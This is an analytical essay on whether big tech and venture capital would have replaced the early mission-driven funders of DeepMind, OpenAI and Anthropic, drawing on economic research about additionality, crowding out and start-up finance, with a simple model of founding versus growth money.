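# Would Big Tech and Venture Capital Have Funded the AI Labs Anyway?

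## What does the replacement argument claim, and about which money?

The replacement argument claims that if certain early funders of artificial intelligence (AI) research had stayed away, technology companies and venture capital would have put up the money instead, so the early funders changed little. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, makes this argument about a $30 million grant that his philanthropic advisers recommended for the AI lab OpenAI in 2017. He gives "effectively 0% of the probability mass to OpenAI not starting up" in a world without the grant.

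The dispute concerns three labs that later built some of the most capable AI systems of their time. DeepMind started in London in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014. OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, started as a non-profit in 2015. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started in early 2021. All three took early money from people who worried that advanced AI could go badly wrong. Several of these funders had ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement named in 2011 that tries to find the ways of giving and working that do the most good. Critics, including some inside the movement, say these funders sped up the technology they feared. The replacement argument is one answer to that criticism.

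Moskovitz's sentence is true but narrower than it seems. OpenAI announced itself in December 2015, about fifteen months before Open Philanthropy (2017) published its reasons for the grant, so the grant could hardly have decided whether the lab would start. It could have changed how fast OpenAI grew, when it next had to raise money and who sat on its board. Moskovitz also makes a much stronger claim about speed, which is harder to check. When another user of the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, asked whether he thought the money had done essentially nothing to accelerate OpenAI, he agreed and added that he hoped Open Philanthropy's involvement had slowed things down.

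### The premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Other capital was available: somebody with no special concern about AI risk had the money and would have put it into a lab of this kind.
2. That capital would have come at about the same time.
3. It would have gone to the same people, so that the same founders and researchers did the work.
4. It would have carried similar terms, meaning a similar price, similar control over the lab and similar promises about how the lab would behave.
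5. Therefore the mission-driven funders had only a small effect on AI progress.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. Capital may be plentiful in general while a particular company still struggles to raise it. A venture capital fund typically has about ten years to return money to its own investors, which makes it a poor fit for a lab that has no product and no date for one. In its last round as an independent company, DeepMind sought $65 million but raised just over $25 million after the planned lead investor stepped back.

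Replacement money might also exist but arrive late. A year's delay matters little in a slow industry, but in a fast one, researchers may take other jobs in the meantime and a rival may publish first. Whether a delay to one lab slows the whole field depends on how many others are close behind.

The premise about people is easy to overlook because money for "AI" can look interchangeable. An investor who passed on Anthropic in 2021 might have backed a different AI company, or Google might have hired the same researchers and paid them out of its own profits. Total spending on AI could then have been about the same, but controlled by other people with different views about safety.

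Two funders can give a lab the same sum but leave it in quite different positions because their terms differ. One may ask for a revenue plan, and the other for a board seat and a say in safety policy.

The argument also needs all four premises to hold. Someone who gives each one an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together about 41%. A person can therefore find every premise plausible and still have no good reason to be confident in the conclusion. The remaining 59% includes cases where a premise fails narrowly (the money comes three months late) as well as badly (it never comes), so it is not the chance that the funders mattered a great deal.

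People sometimes switch to a second argument for the same conclusion without noticing. Even if the premises fail for one lab, and it never gets going without its early donors, AI progress might still look similar if Google or somebody else would have done the same research a little later. This argument is about whether other labs would have replaced that lab, while the argument above is about whether other funders would have replaced its donors. Investors' eagerness to buy shares in a lab is not evidence about whether its discoveries would have been made elsewhere, and a crowded research field does not prove that any given lab could have found another backer.

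Open Philanthropy's own case for the OpenAI grant is hard to reconcile with the full replacement argument. It expected general support for OpenAI to be "likely beneficial on its own", but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It also noted that OpenAI had other significant sources of revenue, and that Open Philanthropy often hesitates to supply too high a proportion of any organisation's budget. Together with Moskovitz's comments, this amounts to a partial version of the replacement argument, in which other people could have supplied the money but would not have used the board seat in the same way. That version may well be right, but it means the funders rely on the first three premises to deflect blame and on the fourth being false to claim credit, whereas accepting all four would rule out both blame and credit.

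### How a start-up raises money

A young company whose sales do not yet cover its costs usually raises money by selling new shares in funding rounds, which are called, in order, seed, Series A, Series B and so on. One investor normally leads the round, negotiating the price and main conditions and putting in a large part of the money. Others then join on the same conditions, but they often hesitate if the lead withdraws.

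Investors and the company set the price by agreeing on a valuation. Suppose they agree that the company is worth $400 million before the round, and investors put in $100 million. The company is then worth $500 million, and the new investors own a fifth of it. Had they agreed on $150 million beforehand, the same $100 million would have bought two-fifths. This matters for the replacement argument because a company that loses an enthusiastic investor can usually still raise money, either by selling a larger share for the same sum or by taking less and raising again sooner. In either case somebody has replaced the missing investor, but the founders own less of the company or have less time before the next round.

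Time here means runway, which is how long the organisation can operate before its cash runs out. A lab that holds $30 million and spends $1.5 million a month has twenty months of runway. If it produces an impressive result in that time, its next round will be easier to raise and at a higher valuation. Early money can therefore matter more than its size suggests, at least when the runway is short and no other funding is likely to arrive soon.

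Shares can bring votes and a board seat as well as a claim on future profits. Founders Fund, the investor Peter Thiel's venture firm, owned 4,490,487 of DeepMind's 16,406,358 shares when Google bought the company, according to the company-register filing that Pulse analyses in *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*. That is about 27%, against 21% for Demis Hassabis, the chief executive and largest holder among the three founders. At the reported price of about $600 million, the fund's stake was worth about $164 million. Founders Fund also had a board seat, though a DeepMind spokesperson told Pulse that the founders always held a majority on the board.

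A lab gets cash from a share sale only when the shares are new. In a secondary sale, one holder sells existing shares to another, and the lab receives nothing. A headline about somebody "investing in" a lab may describe either kind of deal.

Unlike an investor, a grant donor gets no shares, repayment or part of any profit. Some grants pay for a specified project, while others provide general support, which the recipient can spend as it sees fit. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI general support of $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy reports that OpenAI first approached it about money for safety research, and that it responded by proposing this larger grant. A grant can also carry non-monetary terms, much as an investment can. In return for this one, Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and oversaw its safety and governance work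 jointly with one other member.

Who could have replaced a lab's funders depends on whether the lab could sell shares. In 2017 OpenAI was a non-profit, which has no owners and no shares to sell, so a venture capital firm could not have bought a stake in it. OpenAI would have needed either another donor or a for-profit arm that could take investment, like the one it created in 2019. DeepMind and Anthropic sold shares from the beginning, so a replacement investor could have bought the same shares, perhaps at a lower price.

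### The funders and their payments

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, three months after it published the OpenAI grant (GiveWell 2017). In November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving 2025) says that for most of its history it worked mainly as outsourced staff for Good Ventures. At the time of the renaming, it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give over $4 billion in total (Coefficient Giving 2025). Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* has since put the couple's giving through Good Ventures at more than $5 billion. Some of that money went to the effective altruism community itself, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, which makes Open Philanthropy one of the clearest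 examples of an EA-linked funder.

Moskovitz, who also co-founded the software company Asana, is the source of most of that money and has also invested in AI companies in his own name. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invests in technology companies and gives to work on the risks of AI. He advised DeepMind and held a small stake in it. Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and said he was earning money to give it away along effective altruist lines. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Moskovitz recalled that "it felt like plurality was happening" before the collapse, when Bankman-Fried looked like a second very large funder of the same causes.

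The table sets out the payments at issue. The third row gives the total for all of DeepMind's rounds, including the two above it.

| Payment | Date | Amount | Payer | Tie to effective altruism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, first investment | 2010–11 | £1.4 million | Peter Thiel | None; the movement was only about to take its name |
| DeepMind, last independent round | Before January 2014 | Just over $25 million | Horizons Ventures ($13.6 million), Founders Fund ($9.2 million), others including Tallinn's fund | Weak; Tallinn's part was small |
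| DeepMind, all rounds | 2010 to January 2014 | More than $50 million | The above, Elon Musk and others | Weak; Tallinn's fund ended with about 1% of the company |
| OpenAI, grant | March 2017 | $30 million over three years | Open Philanthropy, with Good Ventures' money | Strong |
| Anthropic, Series A | May 2021 | $124 million | Tallinn (lead), James McClave, Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, Eric Schmidt, others | Mixed; strong for the lead and for some of the others |
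| Anthropic, Series B | April 2022 | $580 million | Bankman-Fried (lead), Caroline Ellison, Nishad Singh, McClave, Tallinn, the Center for Emerging Risk Research | Strong for the lead, who supplied most of the money |

Anthropic (2021) named the Series A investors but did not publish how much each invested, so its announcement doesn't show how much of the $124 million was EA-linked. The later Series B announcement also omits individual amounts, though FTX invested about $500 million in that round. Ellison and Singh were senior figures in Bankman-Fried's businesses.

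FTX supplied roughly two-thirds of the $734 million in the OpenAI grant and the two Anthropic rounds. An average over all these payments would therefore mostly reflect FTX, and would be a poor guide to the OpenAI grant or Tallinn's stake in DeepMind.

### Who counts as EA-linked

Effective altruism has no membership roll, and even its largest donor, Moskovitz, is unsure of his standing. "People debate if I'm core I guess," he wrote. He said on another occasion that there was "a serious, live question of what defines an EA right now" and that he couldn't see how to set clear criteria for membership. He was explaining why he had dropped the idea of letting the community vote on grants. His money is still EA-linked, because it was given on the advice of a body shaped by the movement's ideas.

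Thiel is a much poorer fit. A *Book Review* of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis and his co-founder Shane Legg to Thiel at the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected superhuman AI. Yudkowsky was an early writer on the dangers of AI, and his ideas later influenced effective altruism considerably. But the connection was through people interested in AI, before effective altruism had that name. Thiel's motives look like an investor's. According to another *Book review* of Mallaby's history, he liked DeepMind in 2010 partly because backing it was contrarian, and by late 2012 he had given up on investing more because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. A donor worried about AI risk would have had little reason to mind that the idea was popular.

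Musk is harder to classify. He owned 505,051 DeepMind shares, about 3% of the company, and in early 2014 he tried to buy the whole company, by his own account to protect humanity from what Google might do with it. If that account is right, his money was mission-driven, because he was seeking something other than a return. Few people consider him an effective altruist, though, so his part in the early labs is weak evidence of what the movement's donors did. Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, is not usually considered one either. He joined Anthropic's Series A alongside Tallinn and Moskovitz, and nothing in the announcement distinguishes his reasons from those of any other wealthy technology investor.

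These classifications affect the result. If Thiel counts as one of the worried donors, DeepMind appears to owe its start to them. If he doesn't, as the dates and his reasons both suggest, DeepMind is a case of private investors with no tie to effective altruism funding a lab with no product when few others would. Thiel, Horizons Ventures and Schmidt are then examples of the outside capital whose availability the first premise asserts.

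## How do economists tell whether a dollar added anything?

The investments by Thiel and Horizons Ventures show that some outside capital existed, but not how much of a mission-driven funder's money it would have replaced. Economists who study grants, donations and socially motivated investment face the same problem. They use "additionality" to mean the part of an outcome that would not have occurred without the funder. Crowding out happens when one funder's money causes others to give or invest less, and crowding in happens when it causes them to give or invest more.

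### The replacement share

For a single payment the arithmetic is short:

extra funding = D × (1 − r)

D is the sum the funder paid, and r is the share of it that others would have supplied otherwise. Take again the lab that holds $30 million and spends $1.5 million a month, and suppose one donor gave all the money. If nobody else would have given anything, r is 0 and the donor added all twenty months of runway. If others would have covered half, r is 0.5 and the donor added $15 million, or ten months. If r is 0.95, the donor added $1.5 million, or one month.

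The replacement argument implies that r was close to 1 for the early money in DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. But r depends on how long a lab has to replace the money. A lab that loses a donor in March might have no replacement by June (r = 0) but have one by the following spring (r = 0.95). A company with cash in the bank can wait until spring, but a lab about to close can't, which is one reason to treat founding money and growth money separately.

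An r of 0.5 is also ambiguous. It could mean that others would certainly have paid half the money, or that they were equally likely to pay all of it or none. The donor's expected addition is $15 million in both cases, but without the donor the lab would have been smaller in the first case and might well have shut in the second.

Strictly, r is the fall in other people's funding that the payment causes, divided by the payment, so crowding in makes r negative. If the $30 million gift leads others to add $15 million, r is −0.5 and the lab has $45 million more than it would have had.

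### Why an investor adds little in a competitive market

In the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2013, Paul Brest and Kelly Born counted an investment made for social benefit as having impact only if it gave the enterprise more capital, or cheaper capital, than it would otherwise get. By that test, they argued, buying shares in large listed companies has no impact, because even a big purchase hardly moves a market with so many other buyers and sellers. In a reply, David Wood disputed their view that these markets are close to perfect. He pointed to the pressure for short-term gains, which he thought socially motivated investors might help correct.

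Two hypothetical companies do equally valuable work, and each needs $10 million. Commercial investors, who care only about returns, expect the stake on offer in company A to be worth $12 million after allowing for risk, and the stake in company B to be worth $9 million.

1. Left to themselves, commercial investors fund A and turn B down.
2. A social investor arrives with $10 million and buys the stake in A, attracted by its good work and its prospects.
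3. The commercial investor who would have bought that stake puts the money somewhere else. A has the same $10 million as before, so r is 1.
4. If rival bidders force the social investor to accept a smaller stake for the same $10 million, A's founders keep more of their company. A still does the same work.
5. If the social investor buys the stake in B instead, the expected loss is $1 million, but B gets $10 million that nobody else would have supplied. Here r is 0.

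In *The Allocation of Socially Responsible Capital*, Green and Roth (2025) model how investors compete to own socially valuable assets. They identify strategies that bring more impact and higher returns than the most common kinds of social investing. They also find that a firm can sometimes have more impact by becoming more profitable than by directly increasing its social value. This could happen with Company B. If its managers raised the value of the stake from $9 million to $10.5 million, commercial investors would fund it, and the social investor could back another company that still had no investors.

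For an AI lab, then, the answer depends largely on whether commercial investors saw it as A or B when it was raising money. Hindsight misleads here, because a stake that has since multiplied in value may have looked like B at the time. Brest and Born list several reasons why commercial investors pass over companies that would have paid off, including poor information, rigid fund rules and the difficulty of selling a stake later. Some of these applied to DeepMind in 2010, since few investors could judge a research lab with no product. An investor who understands such a company better than others do may both earn a market return and make a difference, although Brest and Born wonder whether some of these deals involve a hidden sacrifice, such as extra risk or unusually costly due diligence.

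They regard investments that openly accept a lower return as having impact almost by definition, since ordinary investors would not offer those terms. A grant is the extreme case because it earns no return. But this compares the funder only with ordinary investors. If a donor such as Open Philanthropy had not given the money, another philanthropist might have.

Mission-driven money can also change a company that has all the capital it wants. In *A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment*, Oehmke and Opp conclude that a fund can get firms to reduce the harm they do to others even when profit-seeking capital is unlimited, provided that the fund may accept a lower return in exchange for less harm than the firm would do without it. For example, a factory might choose between a cheap dirty process and a more expensive clean one. Commercial investors would finance the dirty process anyway, but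 the fund still makes a difference if it covers the extra cost of the clean one on condition that the factory uses it. A comparable investor in an AI lab would have to give up some return in exchange for a change in how the lab works. Buying shares at the going price out of concern for safety would not meet that condition.

### Where the displaced money goes

When a funder displaces somebody else's money, that money becomes available for another use, which the simple formula leaves out. *Revisiting leverage* (2018) explains how GiveWell, a charity evaluator, handled this. GiveWell used "leverage" for a charity's influence on how others spend, and "funging", from "fungibility", for displacing money that another funder would have supplied.

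Its worked example is a charity that buys $5,000 of magic pills and causes a government to spend another $5,000 distributing them. The pills save 1,000 lives. Without the pills, the government would have spent its $5,000 on something that saved 250 lives. In 2011 GiveWell would have added up everyone's costs, giving $10 per life saved. By 2018 it counted only the charity's $5,000 and subtracted the 250 lives that the government would otherwise have saved, giving about $6.67 for each of the remaining 750.

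Funging works in the opposite direction. GiveWell guessed that a typical extra bed-net distribution had about a 40% chance of going unfunded without the Against Malaria Foundation, so r was about 0.6. But GiveWell lowered the charity's estimated cost-effectiveness by only a fifth, because it expected the displaced funders to spend their money on less valuable but still useful programmes. The two figures are roughly consistent if the displaced money did two-thirds as much good elsewhere. GiveWell warned that these estimates involved more guesswork than most of its work.

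The same step can weaken the replacement argument considerably. Suppose a donor puts $100 million into an AI lab, and commercial investors would otherwise have supplied $95 million of it. The lab itself gains only $5 million. But the investors still have their $95 million, and if they put 60% of it into other AI companies, those companies gain $57 million, so the whole field has $62 million more than it would have had. With s as the share of displaced money that stays in AI, the formula becomes:

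extra funding for the field = D × (1 − r + r × s)

If s is 1, the field gains the full $100 million no matter how replaceable the donor was. If capital is so plentiful that every promising AI company already has all it can use, the displaced money has no good use elsewhere in AI, and s is close to 0. For a venture capital fund with a fixed AI budget, s is somewhere between the two. Evidence that investors were eager to fund a lab therefore shows that its donors did little to enlarge that lab, but showing that they did little to enlarge AI also requires evidence about s.

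### Grants and donations to charities

OpenAI was a non-profit when it took its grant, so we can look for a measured value of r in research on charities. *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* (Andreoni 2019) starts from a theory in which donors care only about their own spending and the charity's total budget. If the government taxes them to support the charity, they cut their gifts by the same amount, and r is 1. That prediction fails if people also enjoy giving or care how generous they look.

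Measuring r is difficult because the same event can attract several funders. After a natural disaster, both the government and private donors give more to the Red Cross, so a simple comparison would make it look as though grants attract donations. AI labs pose a similar problem, since an impressive result may bring in donors and venture capital at once even if neither influenced the other.

Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, followed more than 8,000 American charities and estimated crowding out at about 75%, meaning that a charity lost about $750 in private donations, on average, for every $1,000 it received from the government. The loss came mostly from charities cutting back on fundraising rather than from donors reacting to the grants. *Government Grants Crowd Out Fund-Raising by Charities* (2011), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary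 of an earlier draft, reports that charities spent $141 less on fundraising for each $1,000 they received, which cost them about $757 in donations. The direct effect of the grant on donors was slightly positive, at $41.

The same two economists found crowding out of close to 100% among more than 13,000 Canadian charities. Andreoni reports that there, too, people who gave directly gave more after a grant, and that the entire drop in individual giving was in money raised through events such as gala dinners.

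These results suggest that charities put less effort into fundraising when they have a grant than when they don't. OpenAI's leaders would presumably have looked for other donors if Open Philanthropy had said no. But Andreoni's explanation assumes that managers set a yearly target and ease off when they reach it. An AI lab that wants as many researchers and computers as it can afford may never reach such a target, in which case the 75% figure is too high.

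Lottery grants in the United Kingdom, by contrast, seem to have crowded in other funding, most strongly for charities with incomes below £1 million. Andreoni, Payne and Sarah Smith examined more than 5,000 applications from 2002 to 2005 for grants to projects costing over £60,000. A panel of citizens scored each application and then met to choose the winners, sometimes picking one charity over another with a similar or slightly better score. The economists compared how the incomes of winners and losers changed after the decision. Winning raised a charity's total income well beyond the year of the award.

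The lottery typically paid for new activities, and Andreoni has a theory of why such grants might attract other money. If a project has a large fixed cost that no single donor can cover, everyone may hold back because nobody else has committed. One big early gift can get the others to contribute, which is why fundraisers often secure about 30% of their goal from a few large donors before they announce a campaign. Starting a research lab is more like funding such a project than paying a charity's yearly bills, since a lab needs a minimum team before it can do much.

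### Start-ups just above and below the line

DeepMind and Anthropic sold shares, so evidence on start-ups is more relevant to them. Economists can estimate what money does for young companies with a method called regression discontinuity design. Suppose officials rank twenty applicants and have money for five. The fifth and sixth are probably about equally good, but only the fifth gets a grant. If, over hundreds of such contests, firms just above the cutoff do better than firms just below it, the grants are the likely cause. Economists use the firms just below the cutoff to estimate how those just above it would have done without a grant.

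Sabrina Howell applied the method to small-business research grants from the US Department of Energy. Her 2019 report for the department describes the data, ranked applications from 1995 to 2013. The first-stage award was usually about $150,000. In *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), Howell estimated that it raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. The published version, *Financing Innovation* (2017), also reports that the chance roughly doubled, along with large gains in patents and revenue. The effects were stronger for firms short of money. Howell thinks investors probably did not treat the award itself as a mark of quality.

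The second-stage award was much larger, about $1 million, but had almost no measurable effect. NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, in which Howell reviews her research, explains that almost 40% of the first-stage winners did not apply for it, and that a disproportionate number of these had raised venture capital. The rules excluded firms that changed their business strategy or were more than half owned by investors. The result is therefore weak evidence of what $1 million would have done for the most promising firms. Howell did find signs that the programme crowded out private investment among larger firms that won many awards.

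Earlier studies of small-business research grants were less encouraging. Slides from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, summarise two of them. In 1999, Lerner found that winners outgrew comparable firms, but only if they had no earlier awards and were in regions with a lot of venture capital. In 2000, Wallsten compared 367 winners with 90 rejected applicants and concluded that the grants had crowded out private research spending.

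In *The Consequences of Entrepreneurial Finance* (2011), Kerr, Lerner and Schoar studied angel investors, who put their own money into very young companies. The study used records from two American groups, Tech Coast Angels and CommonAngels, covering more than 4,000 start-ups that sought money between 2001 and 2006. According to NBER's summary of the draft, *Consequences of Entrepreneurial Finance* (2010), it focused on 130 start-ups for which interest among a group's members was just above or just below the level that usually led to funding. Those just above were 27% more likely to survive for at least four years, and their web traffic grew more.

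However, Kerr and colleagues found no difference at the threshold in access to further financing. They suggest that the angels' advice and contacts may have helped more than their money. If so, other investors could have replaced the money but not necessarily the help. *The Globalization of Angel Investments* (Lerner, Schoar and colleagues, 2015), a broader study of 13 angel groups in 21 countries, did find that angel support improved later fundraising. The benefits of angel funding did not depend on how active venture capital was in a country, which is some evidence against the obvious explanation for the different findings, that rejected American start-ups had more places to raise money.

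Howell and several co-authors also followed researchers at 22 American universities whose federal funding fell. These researchers became about half as likely to start a high-technology company and twice as likely to appear as inventors on a patent, and they published less, especially basic research. Howell attributes this partly to a shift towards private funders, whose contracts often claim rights over the results. Replacement money did arrive for some of this work, but it changed what the researchers produced and who controlled it. This is a reason not to assume the fourth premise of the replacement argument, that the substitute money would have come on similar terms.

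### From ordinary firms to three labs

An average can hide very different individual cases. Assuming an award never puts an investor off, Howell's estimate implies that of 100 firms near the line, ten would raise venture capital with or without the grant, nine would raise it only because of the grant, and 81 would not raise it either way. The "doubling" describes the group rather than any single firm, and the study can't identify which nine owed their investors to the award. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each had their own r, so an average taken from other organisations gives at best a rough starting guess.

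The starting guess is poor for labs like these because the threshold studies compare borderline applicants. More than 90% of the start-ups that approached the two American angel groups did not attract significant support, while a few had overwhelming support from the members. A comparison at the threshold leaves out those few, and a lab with several eager investors would be among them. The AI labs also received much larger sums. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was 200 times the size of a typical first-stage energy award, and Anthropic's Series B was nearly 4,000 times the size.

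Investors may also behave differently when the possible payoff is enormous. Howell and her colleagues studied the tax credits that most US states offer angel investors. The credits increased the number of angel investments by about 18% but did not seem to create more high-technology firms or jobs. Some of the money went into deals that would have happened anyway. In Howell's account, professional investors who hope for a rare, very large win care little about a modest discount. An investor who believes that a lab could become one of the world's most valuable companies will probably pay somewhat more for a stake, and a small discount won't persuade an investor who doubts it. For a frontier lab, r would therefore tend towards 0 or 1, depending on whether enough investors believed in the lab at the time, rather than towards the moderate averages in the studies.

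People also ask about these three labs because they succeeded. Howell's sample includes firms that achieved little after winning a grant, but a history of today's leading AI labs leaves out any that took money from worried donors and then failed. Looking only at the labs that succeeded makes early funding seem more important than it would have seemed in advance.

The finding most likely to carry over is that money matters more to small, young organisations that are short of it than to larger ones with other backers. For a single lab, the best evidence about r is its own fundraising record: which offers it refused, who withdrew, how long the round took and what price it got. In DeepMind's last independent round, for example, other investors did not fill the gap of about $40 million left when the planned lead stepped back. But the withdrawal may have scared some of them off, and DeepMind might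 have raised more if the lead had never been involved.

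## Why does it matter whether money founds a lab or enlarges it?

The same $2 million can pay for a new lab's first year or for a day of a very large lab's work. A lab's start or survival depends on founding money, while growth money determines how large an established lab gets or how fast it grows. Growth money is usually easier to replace, because by then outsiders can look at the lab's results and the lab can often wait.

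### The minimum size of a lab

Suppose four university researchers want to start a lab. Paying themselves, four colleagues and a computing bill for a year would take $2 million. They would probably still leave their jobs with $1.9 million, but with $500,000 they would stay where they are, and the money would produce nothing. The threshold for starting the lab lies somewhere between those sums, and money matters far more near it than elsewhere. Once the lab is running, another $500,000 pays for an extra researcher or more computing, and without it the lab does a little less.

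A threshold also makes funders wait for one another, as in Andreoni's theory of projects with a large fixed cost. *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* (List and Lucking-Reiley, 2002) tested the theory by asking 3,000 households to contribute to a university campaign and varying how much of the goal the university said it already had. Raising that share from 10% to 67% increased contributions nearly sixfold. The households expected no return, so the figure doesn't apply to investors. But an investor who could supply only a quarter of the $2 million has the same reason to wait for others.

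Early money can also turn a company into one that investors compete to fund. In Howell's study of energy research grants, the awards seem to have turned some firms into profitable investments, and more than two-thirds of the increase in venture funding came within two years. Competition among investors in a later round is therefore poor evidence that they would have funded the company at the start, because the early money may be what made it worth investing in.

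The size of a payment and the name of the round don't determine whether it is founding money or growth money. A rescue that keeps a large lab from closing is founding money by the definition above. A small first investment that five other people wanted to make has an effect closer to that of growth money.

### A simple model

The replacement share r from the previous section can't tell a lab that would have been half the size from a lab with an even chance of not existing. A model that separates those cases needs four quantities:

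- q is the chance that no replacement appears if the funder stays away, so that the lab never exists (or closes).
- d is the delay to the lab, in months, if a replacement does appear.
- L is the setback to the whole field, in months, if the lab never exists.
- s is the share of the lab's delay that passes through to the field, from 0 to 1. (In the previous section s stood for something else, the share of displaced money that stays in AI.)

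Then:

expected setback without the funder = q × L + (1 − q) × s × d

The first term covers the case in which the lab never starts, and the second covers the case in which it starts late. The result measures only speed, so someone who thinks AI is moving too fast would welcome the setback.

The values of q and d depend on other funders, and L and s depend on other labs. If rivals would have done the same work almost at once, L and s are close to 0, and the funder hardly affected the field even if the lab would not have existed without it. The product s × d should not normally exceed L, since a lab that starts late does at least as much as one that never starts.

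The table applies the formula to the invented lab twice, first when one investor offers $2 million and few others are interested, and again several years later, when the lab raises $500 million and many investors want to take part. All the inputs are made up, and L and s stay the same so that the effect of the other two is easier to see.

| | $2 million seed investment | $500 million later round |
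|---|---|---|
| q | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| d | 6 months | 3 months |
| L | 12 months | 12 months |
| s | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| q × L | 4.8 months | 0.12 months |
| (1 − q) × s × d | 0.9 months | 0.74 months |
| Expected setback | 5.7 months | 0.86 months |

The seed investment has more than six times the effect of a later round 250 times its size. Most of the seed investment's effect comes from the chance that the lab would never start without it, so doubling the delay, d, from three months to six adds only 0.9 months to its 5.7. The same change nearly doubles the later round's effect, to 1.6 months, because most of that effect comes from delay.

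Each percentage point of q changes the result by a little over three days in either column, but q is very hard to estimate early on. Reasonable people could put it anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7 for the seed investment, a difference of more than five months. With many bidders in the later round, q might lie between 0 and 0.03, a difference of about ten days.

The value of L is nearly as doubtful. If rivals were close enough behind to cut L from twelve months to two, the seed investment's effect would fall from 5.7 months to 1.7.

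### What q might be

Start-ups that investors turned down give some idea of q. Kerr and colleagues tracked 71 companies that two American angel groups seriously considered but did not fund. Only 21 raised venture finance from anyone else, which suggests a q of about 0.7. But by the end of 2010, 40 of the 71 were still operating, had gone public or had found a good buyer, so at least 19 did so without any venture money. If only the other 31 count as failures, q is about 0.44.

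Even 0.44 is probably too high, because about 24% of the companies that the angels did fund also failed. The model assumes that a lab survives whenever its funder pays, so the better figure is the extra risk of failure without the angels' money, which was about 20 percentage points. In the seed example, the setback is 8.9 months if q is 0.7 and 3.6 months if q is 0.2. The same records support either value of q, depending on whether replacing a funder means finding another investor or simply surviving.

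This also simply compares companies that the angels chose with companies they didn't, so some of the gap must reflect the angels' selection. The larger group's figures leave out companies that withdrew their applications, mostly because venture capital firms had funded them, which makes replacement look rarer than it was. NBER's *How Angel Investors Help Startup Firms* gives a smaller effect for the broader study by Lerner and colleagues, in which companies with angel backing were at least 14% more likely to survive for 18 months or more. The economists thought their results might still be an upper bound, since they had studied fairly prominent groups.

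The state of the market matters too. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Financing Risk and Innovation*, model an investor who expects money to be scarce when a company next needs it. The investor could protect the company by giving it more at the start, but would then lose the chance to stop after a bad first result. That chance is worth most when an idea is very new and likely to fail, so investors who fear a shortage turn towards safer companies. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf suggest that extremely novel technologies may need a "hot" market to get through their first years. If they are right, q for a research lab with no product could be low in a boom and high two years later, even with the same founders and plan.

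Growth money can disappear as well. Townsend (2015), in *Propagation of Financial Shocks*, found that when the technology bubble burst, companies outside information technology whose investors also held internet companies became much less likely to raise further money than similar companies whose investors had less at stake in the internet. A weak company should have put off all its investors alike, but among venture firms that had backed the same company, those with more internet holdings were less likely to invest again.

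In a crash like that, all the bidders for the invented lab's $500 million could withdraw at once. If q rose to 0.15 and d to nine months, the expected setback would be 3.7 months, closer to the seed investment's 5.7 months than to the 0.86 months in the table.

### When replacement is only partial

The model allows for a lab that starts late or never starts. Several other outcomes are possible, and for an AI lab some are more likely.

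A replacement investor might offer $1 million instead of $2 million. The founders could then hire all eight people for six months, and probably run out of cash before they had anything to show, or hire four people for a year. If the smaller team needed four more months to reach the same result, d would rise from six months to ten and the expected setback to 6.3 months. Staff can make up part of a shortfall by accepting lower pay at first in return for more later. Howell and J. David Brown studied small firms that won research grants, and NBER reports signs that those short of cash had been paying their workers this way. AI researchers with generous offers from large companies may be less willing to accept such terms.

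The money might instead come from a buyer who wants the whole company. The lab could then grow faster than it would have with its original investor, which would make the setback negative. But the buyer would control what the lab publishes, sells and refuses to build. The purchase would count as full replacement under a formula that measures only speed, even though it fails the premise about terms.

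If the lab never starts, its founders may still do similar work as employees of a large technology company. L should then be much smaller than if they had left the field. If this happens in half the cases in which nobody replaces the seed investor, and the field then loses four months instead of twelve, the average L falls to eight months and the expected setback to 4.1 months. How much L falls in a real case depends on whether the company lets the team stay together and pursue the same ideas.

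### Were the later funders just as necessary?

Someone might object that this gives early funders too much credit. The invented lab would have achieved little without the $500 million from its later funders, so they were necessary too, and being first is no reason for a larger share of the credit.

The objection is correct about later money as a whole. Suppose the lab's work moved the field forward by twelve months, and the lab needed its founders, its seed investor and its later investors as a group, none of which could have been replaced. If any one of the three had been missing, all twelve months would have been lost. Each is therefore counterfactually responsible for twelve months, so the credit adds up to 36 months for twelve months of progress.

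Epidemiologists have the same problem with diseases that need several causes. In an example from Pearce and Greenland (2022), *On the evolution of concepts*, 35 people in a group of 1,000 fall ill, 34 of them because of smoking, asbestos or both. Removing smoking would prevent 30 of the cases, and removing asbestos would prevent 25. These add up to more than 34 because 21 people fell ill only through the combination, so removing either cause would have prevented their illness, and they are counted twice. Each figure measures the effect of removing one cause while the other stays, so the two can't be read as shares of a total. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes people making that mistake with breast cancer, by taking an estimate that the main known risk factors account for about 25% of cases to mean that the other 75% is unexplained. Likewise, if a seed investor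 was responsible for 80% of a lab's achievements, other contributors could still be responsible for more than 20%.

As Rothman and Greenland (2005) point out in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, how important a cause looks also depends on how often the other causes it needs are present. Whether a lab exists often depends on an investor's decision when able researchers are plentiful and investors are rare, but on the researchers' decision when investors are plentiful.

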